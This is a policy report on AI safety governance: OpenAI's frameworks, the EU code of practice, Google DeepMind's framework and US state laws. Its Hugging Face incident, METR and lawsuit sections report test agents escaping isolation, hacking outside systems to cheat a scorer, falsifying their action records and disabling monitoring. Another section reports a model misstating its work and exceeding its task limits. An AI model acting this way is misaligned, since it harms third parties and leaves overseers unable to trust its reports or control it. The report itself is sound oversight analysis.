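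OpenAI published its narrower interpretation in the model report for GPT-5.3-Codex, so it settled what the rule meant while deciding whether the model complied. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not find the original wording ambiguous. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the episode especially embarrassing because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it when needed. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

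### A second framework for the law

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28, 2026. It serves as the framework that California's law requires and as the public summary of the one that the EU code requires. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach and that the new document applied the relevant parts to specific legal duties.

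| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
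| Thresholds | High and Critical, each with required safeguards | Three tiers per risk, but none for manipulation; safeguards not fixed by tier |
| Models covered | New or updated systems that might cross a threshold, including major internal agents | Released models that the two laws cover; internal use "in some cases" |
| Who approves changes | Safety Advisory Group recommends, executives decide | Legal function oversees the process; a board committee and the OpenAI Ireland board oversee major changes |

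The new framework covers internal use only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and OpenAI does not specify which cases count.

The 2026 framework also divides responsibility differently. Safety staff can still propose changes to it, but the legal function decides which ones are needed. Major changes also go to the Safety and Security Committee, and OpenAI must publish them with its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI's American operating company is responsible for compliance in California. OpenAI Ireland is responsible in Europe, and its board oversees systemic risk, the EU's term for large-scale dangers from the most powerful models. The framework does not explicitly give this board the power to block a release.

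### Wider scope, narrower promises

OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is the clearest sign that the law widened its review. In April 2025 the company decided that persuasion did not meet its criteria, but thirteen months later it included harmful manipulation in a document written to satisfy regulators. OpenAI still calls its work on the subject "exploratory", so the law is a more likely explanation than a change of mind about the danger. Loss of control also became a separate risk category, after the 2025 version had divided it among self-improvement and several research categories. The definition of severe harm now includes much smaller disasters, and OpenAI must consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

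So far, the law has lengthened OpenAI's list of risks more than it has changed its tests. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of three of the four risks before release. It has no such method for the fourth, manipulation, and prefers to watch for abuse after release. Most of its tiers for loss of control are also exploratory.

The promises themselves became weaker. The top tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons closely follow the old definitions of Critical, but the legal framework does not require OpenAI to halt development when a model reaches them. OpenAI promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and it judges what is acceptable. The framework also omits the requirement at the centre of the Midas Project's complaint. OpenAI published it less than four months after that complaint, and it is much like what a company would write to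 limit its risk of being found in violation.

The timing does not prove OpenAI's motive. OpenAI kept the stricter framework in force and describes the two documents as jointly setting out its practices. Some of the loose wording is older than the law, since OpenAI promised outside testing in the 2025 version only when "available and feasible". It is also unclear how much the division between documents protects OpenAI, because a state can use consumer protection law against a company whose public safety promises are misleading, whichever document they appear in. California did so before the end of the year.

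### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, partly to decide what safeguards they would need. It had meant to keep the models isolated from the internet and, in these tests, from one another. Many of them got online anyway, exchanged messages and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They were trying to cheat on the test. They also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, where a security alert exposed them on July 19, several days after the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

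The company had missed earlier signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts that in late May one team saw models using the internet without permission and leaving each other messages. When the activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it did not know how significant those messages were. Staff repaired the system and the evaluations resumed.

The safety evaluation itself created the danger, because the models ran without some of the protections that customers' versions have. OpenAI later found that restoring part of the usual ChatGPT setup could make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test. The company also monitored the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works) of most coding agents that its staff used, but nobody had turned on this monitoring for these evaluations.

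OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be somewhat generous, because the company had already used the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour. Even so, it points to a gap in monitoring coverage. The Safety Advisory Group could have worked exactly as the framework intends and still not have prevented the attack, because it mainly reviews test results and the harm happened during the tests.

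### What METR learned about oversight

METR, the research group that also reviewed Anthropic's risk report, sent two of its staff and a contractor to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some called it unethical, but they took part anyway. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer would grade them.

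The most important finding for internal review is that many agents looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions, because they wrongly believed the scorer would read it to check for cheating. About 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined contained false entries. The ones METR noticed were small trials, but it could not rule out others that were better hidden. Reviewers rely on such records to judge what a model did, so they can no longer assume the records are accurate. More encouragingly, the agents seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning, which is what OpenAI's monitors read.

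METR did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether its planned remedies would work. Both questions fell outside the investigation OpenAI had agreed to, which covered the agents' behaviour. The account of the missed warnings and inactive monitors therefore comes from OpenAI alone. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use from OpenAI for its analysis. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, none of the removed information was important to its conclusions. It also said that it had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this had affected some of its judgements about drafting and redaction.

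METR wants later investigations to go further. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents of agent misbehaviour at major developers. It wants outside researchers to lead or review the investigations of the worst ones, and to be allowed to run the models involved and study their training data.

### What OpenAI changed

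OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released, is trained by trial and error or tested with access to software tools. For its newer Astra models, the rule covers any use with tools. The company also clarified who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The people on duty can therefore interrupt work, while the Safety Advisory Group can only make recommendations.

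The company also paused part of the training of its latest models while it strengthened security, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that the company published rules for disclosing incidents on September 16. Under these rules, it leans towards disclosure even when it is unsure how much an incident matters.

On August 6, after reviewing early results from Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities under its Preparedness Framework. The framework's 2025 text calls for a halt in development at that level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter controls and paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. This satisfies the framework if the new controls amount to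 the safeguards OpenAI was required to specify, and OpenAI itself judged whether they did. Still, the result interrupted internal work on an unreleased model, which few safety evaluations have done.

In late September, OpenAI went further and cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that the model misstated what it had done in some internal tests and tended to exceed the limits of its tasks. The framework has no capability threshold for either fault. OpenAI's safety staff held the model to a standard that neither of its frameworks spells out, and the company cancelled the release as a result. It kept the underlying model, and Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reported that later versions would build on it after further training.

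### David Robinson's resignation

By early October, David Robinson, who had helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, had resigned. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that the company's culture was broken and that AI developers were not being nearly careful enough.

Robinson objects to "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, finding the problems and then fixing them. He did not ask for another rule. As NDTV Profit's *Inside OpenAI's Latest Safety Lead Exit* summarises his argument, the method allows occasional failures, which become more dangerous as models improve. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* quotes his proposals that developers draw on the safety expertise of other fields, and that they not build significantly more capable systems until new science can ensure that the models behave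 well when unobserved.

OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. The cancelled release and the paused training support the reply, but OpenAI paused the training only after an attack, which is the sequence Robinson criticizes. Robinson knew how the company prepared its reports, so his criticism carries more weight than an outsider's would, though his resignation essay is one person's account.

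### California's lawsuit

Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and that this created a public nuisance and was an unfair business practice. Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", given that OpenAI chose to test such models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

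According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state counts at least 80 incidents and accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Bonta cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If so, the monitoring that OpenAI expanded after July also has weaknesses.

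OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It points to its technical report, the independent report, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards, and says it will keep working with the attorney general's office. Anthropic's models had also broken into real websites during tests, so the problem is not OpenAI's alone, but that does not answer the charge that OpenAI misled the public about its own controls. To argue that the attack was foreseeable, the state can cite the company's own account of the warnings in May and the monitors that were not running. OpenAI can answer that its agents exploited flaws nobody had known about. No court has yet ruled on these arguments.

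California wants a judge to order OpenAI to test and develop its models safely, pay penalties and give up profits from the practices at issue. Depending on its wording, such an order could set internal evaluation requirements that OpenAI could not revise, though it can revise both of its frameworks. Fifteen other states have jointly demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a state court to bar OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight.

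## The EU code of practice and Google DeepMind's safety framework

OpenAI wrote its second framework partly for the European Union, whose AI Act sets extra duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model usually qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to Prompt Media's *Normele UE privind modelele de IA de uz general* (2025). Developers must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, of such models. They must also test the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

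The Act leaves open how a company should do this. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) turned the duties into ten commitments, which make up the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The Commission had appointed these independent experts about nine months before it released the code on July 10, 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought the chapter might shape what people expect of AI developers well beyond Europe. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can choose another way to comply. Following the code does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the law.

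### From legal duty to internal procedure

A company that signs the code starts by writing a safety framework. It gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The framework sets risk tiers, which work like capability thresholds, and describes the safeguards that each tier requires. It also estimates when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. During development, staff run lighter tests at points the company chooses, such as after a certain amount of training. They do a full assessment before a model goes on the market.

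Staff start by identifying the risks, and every assessment must cover four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also look for other risks, using broad categories such as public health and fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm.

Next they analyse each risk by collecting information from outside the company, testing the model, tracing the paths from the model to the harm, and estimating how likely and severe the harm would be. Testers need suitable expertise, such as three years of work in a relevant field, and enough time. The code suggests at least 20 business days. Testers must also elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenario could. The final estimate can be much less exact than the testing, as a rating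 such as "moderate" is acceptable under the code.

The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable by comparing the results with its tiers, leaving a safety margin because tests can miss abilities and safeguards can fail. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary restrict, withhold or recall the model. The rules make development, release and use all depend on this review, but a company can pass it by being lenient, because it both writes and applies the criteria.

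The safeguards have to withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. Security measures must protect the model's weights against insiders and against outside groups without state backing. Samwald and colleagues describe such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. These security measures aren't required for a model if a more capable one is already free to download.

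The company puts the results in a model report for the AI Office. It must justify its decision in detail, name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office receives the report by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if it has an interim version and considers the company to be acting in good faith. The AI Office therefore doesn't approve models in advance. The company must update the report if its justification no longer holds and, with some exceptions, every six months for its most capable models. It publishes a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

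The code also requires companies to divide responsibility for risks among different people. A company meets this requirement if a board committee oversees the risks, the executives in charge of research and products manage them, and another executive, who runs neither, monitors that work. A head of internal audit, or someone similar, tells the board whether the controls are adequate. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not require the members of its Safety Advisory Group to be independent in the way the monitoring executive is.

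Deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for an infringement of fundamental rights. The count starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must submit a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

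Once a model is on the market, the company reviews the framework at least every 12 months. It assesses adequacy, meaning whether the procedures suit its current models and those it expects over the next year, and adherence, meaning whether staff have followed them. It must do this sooner if it has reason to think either has seriously weakened, for example after a near miss. It must also explain every change in a changelog.

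These steps leave a gap for models that stay inside the company. A developer must complete the full assessment before putting a model on the market, but may run only the lighter tests on an unreleased model unless their results show that more testing is needed. OpenAI's research model in the Hugging Face incident was unreleased.

### Outside evaluators and the exceptions

In addition to running its own tests for the full assessment, a company must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" under Appendix 3.5. The evaluators may not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and they must have the same quality of access, information and time as internal testers.

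There are two exceptions. The first covers a model that is at least as safe as one the company has already assessed or had on the market before the code appeared. The new model must score no higher on relevant quick tests, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and the company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. The second applies if the company cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

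Interface, a think tank, recommended a stricter rule that would allow an exemption only if a four-week search found nobody suitable. The code also allows an exemption after a search of about the same length, but it adds the exception for similar models. That exception makes sense for a minor update, though the company itself judges how similar the models are.

The company also chooses the evaluators, who cannot block a release. After release, however, it must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, again with an exception for similarly safe models. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

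### Who signed

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright, so it made the same safety commitments as the full signatories. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it, and it has to show by other means that it meets the same legal duties.

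### Google DeepMind's framework, version by version

Google DeepMind had a safety framework more than a year before the EU code of practice existed. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter post by a GovAI researcher, lists the company as the third frontier developer to adopt one. The framework centres on capability thresholds for severe harm, called "critical capability levels".

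| Version | Timing | Main content or changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 17, 2024 | Before the experts began drafting the code | First version of the framework |
| 2.0, February 4, 2025 | During drafting | Measures against models that deceive people |
| 3.0, September 22, 2025 | Two months after the code | Harmful manipulation; wider oversight of internal use; explicit decisions on acceptable risk |
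| 3.1, April 17, 2026 | Nine months after the code | Lower "tracked" thresholds; stronger security; a five-step process; a section on governance |

Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) linked version 2.0 to worries that models might trick people into giving up control. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) describes it as covering misuse and "deceptive alignment", in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. Google DeepMind was therefore working on one form of loss of control before the code made the subject compulsory.

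Version 3.0 came closer to the code in both scope and procedure. It added a threshold for harmful manipulation, as iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported, two months after the code had made covering that risk compulsory. Google DeepMind's (2025) announcement described systematic risk identification, analysis of a model's capabilities and "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". The code has the same three stages in the same order. But version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still took an exploratory approach to misalignment and set no explicit criteria for accepting that risk.

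Version 3.1 set such criteria by introducing "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe, including one for models that can understand their situation and get around basic oversight. When a model reaches that level, Google must periodically assess the risk of misalignment, including the risk from internal uses such as automating AI research. Version 3.1 also raised the recommended security for models that cross the misuse thresholds, to protect against insiders and well-resourced groups without state backing. The code requires protection against both.

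### What the wording shows

Some of the wording in version 3.1 closely follows the code. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for a review at least once a year, or sooner if there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy or Google's adherence to it "has been materially undermined". The code has the same triggers in nearly the same words, and its review has the same two parts. Both documents also address whether safeguards might be "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted", and both call for "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters".

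Such specific phrases are unlikely to match by chance. Because the code came first, Google's wording probably comes from it. That is an inference, since the framework never mentions the code or the AI Act. It credits a wider discussion and cites the UK government, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and an industry group. Some of the wording could have reached Google through a model framework that METR had already published, which marked the parts taken from the code.

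The timing of Google's changes is less clear than the similarity in wording. Version 3.1's changelog does not list the yearly review as a change, so Google may have adopted it earlier. The experts had begun drafting the code before version 2.0 came out, so Google could have prepared for the rules before they were final. Frontier Risk thinks the clearer process in version 3.1 makes it easier to see how Google meets some of its regulatory obligations. But similar wording cannot show whether Google would have made the same changes without the code, or whether any of its release decisions changed.

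Other parts of the framework are weaker than the code. For misuse, Google DeepMind requires deployment safeguards to reduce the risk to an acceptable level before an external release, but not before internal use or further development. It uses outside evaluations "as appropriate". It aims to inform governments if a model crosses a critical threshold and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, while the code requires a report to the AI Office before any covered model goes on the market. The governance section is a single paragraph and, as Frontier Risk points out, does not identify who can block a release or how Google settles internal disagreements.

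These differences do not prove that Google is breaking its commitments, because the code lets a company publish a shortened framework and give the full one to the AI Office. Google may therefore have promised regulators more than it has published. Anthropic and OpenAI each published a separate document for their legal duties. Frontier Risk considers this separation unnecessary, so it tentatively welcomed that Google had not done the same.

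### The AI Office's powers and their dates

The duties for new models took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models already on the market in August 2025 into compliance. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, delayed other parts of the Act but not enforcement for general-purpose models. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), it moved the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

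The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to correct problems. An implementing regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, covers its access to models, including through source code, and its use of independent experts. In serious cases the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

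The Commission can therefore block a model, which regulators cannot do under the US state laws on frontier AI. But it can normally do so only after a company has decided to release the model, because the code does not require approval before release.

The AI Office has gained 38 employees and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a panel of 60 independent experts supports the office.

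### The first requests

The new powers came into force days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Commission officials said both companies had told them before going public. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious breach of this kind, so it matters when each company learned that its models were responsible.

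The AI Office sent its first requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers. Mondaq gives the date as August 29, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, and covered safety, security and copyright. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. The Commission asked how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*.

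The Commission's public warnings soon became sharper. On September 11, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Regnier also raised the possibility of recalling models, which the Commission had not done before in connection with specific incidents. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself.

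In October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests. She also said that a company should not market a system it calls very dangerous, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Commission has not published the full list of recipients, so it is unclear whether Google had to answer the safety questions.

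By October 11, the Commission was reviewing the replies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A request may lead to a formal investigation, but it does not mean that a company has broken the law.

### Judgement or documentation

The code gives some reason to fear that required review will become paperwork. Signatories must write a framework, scenarios, forecasts, model reports, updates and changelogs, and keep some of these records for ten years. Staff might choose the assessment that is easiest to defend on paper over the one from which they would learn most about the model.

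The code leaves most methods to developers, who choose their own tests and thresholds. They can reuse earlier assessments that still apply, and smaller firms can write shorter reports. Samwald and colleagues also want regulators to recognise a more efficient method if a developer can show that it works at least as well. This should help as tests improve, since Anthropic found that fixed rules quickly went out of date.

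But the freedom that limits paperwork also makes it harder to hold a company to its promises. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve company frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" made it difficult to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its commitments. The code also often calls for "appropriate" measures, which it defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. That definition still leaves much room for disagreement.

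Some of the required documents could nevertheless improve decisions. A company that must state in advance what would invalidate its safety argument will find it harder to reinterpret a rule while applying it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. Random samples let the AI Office check whether a company has described its test results fairly. The August requests also covered what companies had done about outside evaluators' safety recommendations, and a company can give a good answer only if it acted on them or had good reasons not to.

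## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. All three grew out of SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a way to shut a model down completely before they began training it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. They would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Fines could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $20 million and $60 million for a model with $200 million in computing costs. From January 2026, developers would also have had to hire an outside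 auditor every year and show the attorney general the unredacted report on request, according to LegiPlex, a bill-tracking site.

Critics of SB 1047 feared that it would stifle innovation and harm open-source AI, and some called its shutdown requirement technically infeasible. Newsom mainly objected that the bill covered every large model regardless of risk, according to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025). He then set up an expert working group. Its leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a prominent opponent of the bill, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. The group nevertheless supported outside risk evaluations, partly because developers do not always volunteer information about their testing and security.

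Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, introduced SB 53 in 2025. One draft required yearly outside audits starting in 2030. *SB 53*, an analysis of that draft by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that the delay would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The version Newsom signed on September 29, 2025 keeps the disclosure rules and gives developers 15 days to report an incident. It has no audit requirement, no shutdown requirement and no duties before training.

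### What SB 53 requires of internal review

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's usual threshold, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It deals with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Unlike the EU code, SB 53 does not list harmful manipulation.

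A large developer's framework must address ten topics, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces from the law. They include capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights and internal governance. The developer must also describe how it reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". However, the law only requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each topic and sets no minimum standard. A company could apparently satisfy the item on outside evaluators by explaining that it rarely uses them.

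SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. They could cover an unreleased system such as Anthropic's Model 2, but the developer writes them, and officials do not automatically receive the underlying test results.

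OpenAI may have interpreted SB 53's requirement on internal use narrowly. The law requires a developer's framework to address dangers from internal use of its models, and it gives the risk that a model gets around human oversight as one example. That is the only internal-use risk that OpenAI's 2026 legal framework covers.

When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. A system card with this information is enough. Anthropic and OpenAI already published system cards, so for them the rule mostly made an existing practice mandatory. Legislators acknowledged this in the bill's findings, but they also found that not every developer reported consistently or in enough detail.

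California's *SB 53* requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual death, bodily injury or catastrophe. The fourth involves a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

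The Hugging Face attack was a break-in at a software platform, so only the fourth kind plausibly fits it. OpenAI's agents falsified some records, and the test they were taking measured hacking rather than deception. But lawyers could argue over whether a few false entries showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Newsom later asked experts to add loss-of-control incidents like this attack to the definition, which suggests his office doubted the existing wording was enough.

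SB 53 also requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers and violations. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except those the report accuses. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming has to rely on California's older whistleblower law. SB 53 may partly explain why Anthropic revised its reporting policy in February 2026.

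### Enforceable promises and vague wording

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own framework. Suppose a company has promised in its framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before its staff use the model widely. Before 2026, skipping the test would mainly have put the company's reputation at risk, but now the attorney general can sue. If the company also says it ran the test, it may be liable for a materially false statement about its compliance, unless it made the statement in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it.

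This may give safety staff more influence inside the company. An executive in a hurry will find it harder to overrule a colleague who can show that skipping a test is illegal than one who only thinks the test is important.

The same rule gives a company's lawyers a reason to weaken the promise. If the framework calls for testing "as appropriate", the state will struggle to prove a violation, whereas each detailed promise adds legal risk. OpenAI's legal framework, which leaves out the older framework's commitment to halt development, is consistent with this incentive. But SB 53 did not create the problem, since researchers had found plenty of vague wording in company frameworks before the law took effect.

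Several things limit how vague a company can be. It must cover all ten topics, its employees and critics will read the result, and it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days of making it. It could still follow a weaker rule for almost a month before the public learns of the change. The fine probably has little influence. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, and most companies the law covers earn far more. They would probably worry more about a lawsuit's publicity and the internal documents it might reveal.

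An early version of New York's bill, published by the New York State Senate, addressed vague wording more directly. It required a developer to write its rules in enough detail that an outsider could readily tell whether the developer had followed them. The final law uses California's wording instead.

### New York's RAISE Act before and after amendment

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, went well beyond disclosure. According to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025), it would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could then have judged the release decision, and a company could not have defended a reckless release by showing that it had followed its own policy. Developers would also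 have had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

The early version also defined a safety incident more broadly than California does. Its definition covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls, if either showed an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack would have fitted this definition much more easily.

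New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She wrote that the bill as passed would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

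The amended RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the main violations as failing to file a required document, making false or misleading statements, failing to report an incident and failing to follow one's own framework. Releasing an unreasonably dangerous model is no longer among them. The amendments also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

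New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline, which starts once a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. It also created an office in the Department of Financial Services to receive reports and write regulations. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that under the original bill, the attorney general would have overseen developers' safety plans. The new office may prove more important than the shorter deadline, because it can add reporting requirements without a new law. An early draft of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general revise the law's main definitions, but the final version only lets a state department recommend revisions to the legislature.

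### Illinois adds an audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It uses the same thresholds and much of the same text as the California and New York laws, but also requires a yearly outside audit. Pritzker signed it about two weeks before OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack, so the audit requirement was not a response to that incident.

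| Bill or law | Status | Main developers covered | Incident deadline | Maximum fine | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Developers of very large models | 72 hours | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | Yearly from 2026 |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; revenue above $500 million | 15 days | $1 million per violation | None |
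| New York RAISE Act, as passed | Replaced by the amended act | More than $100 million spent on computing | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million | In an early version |
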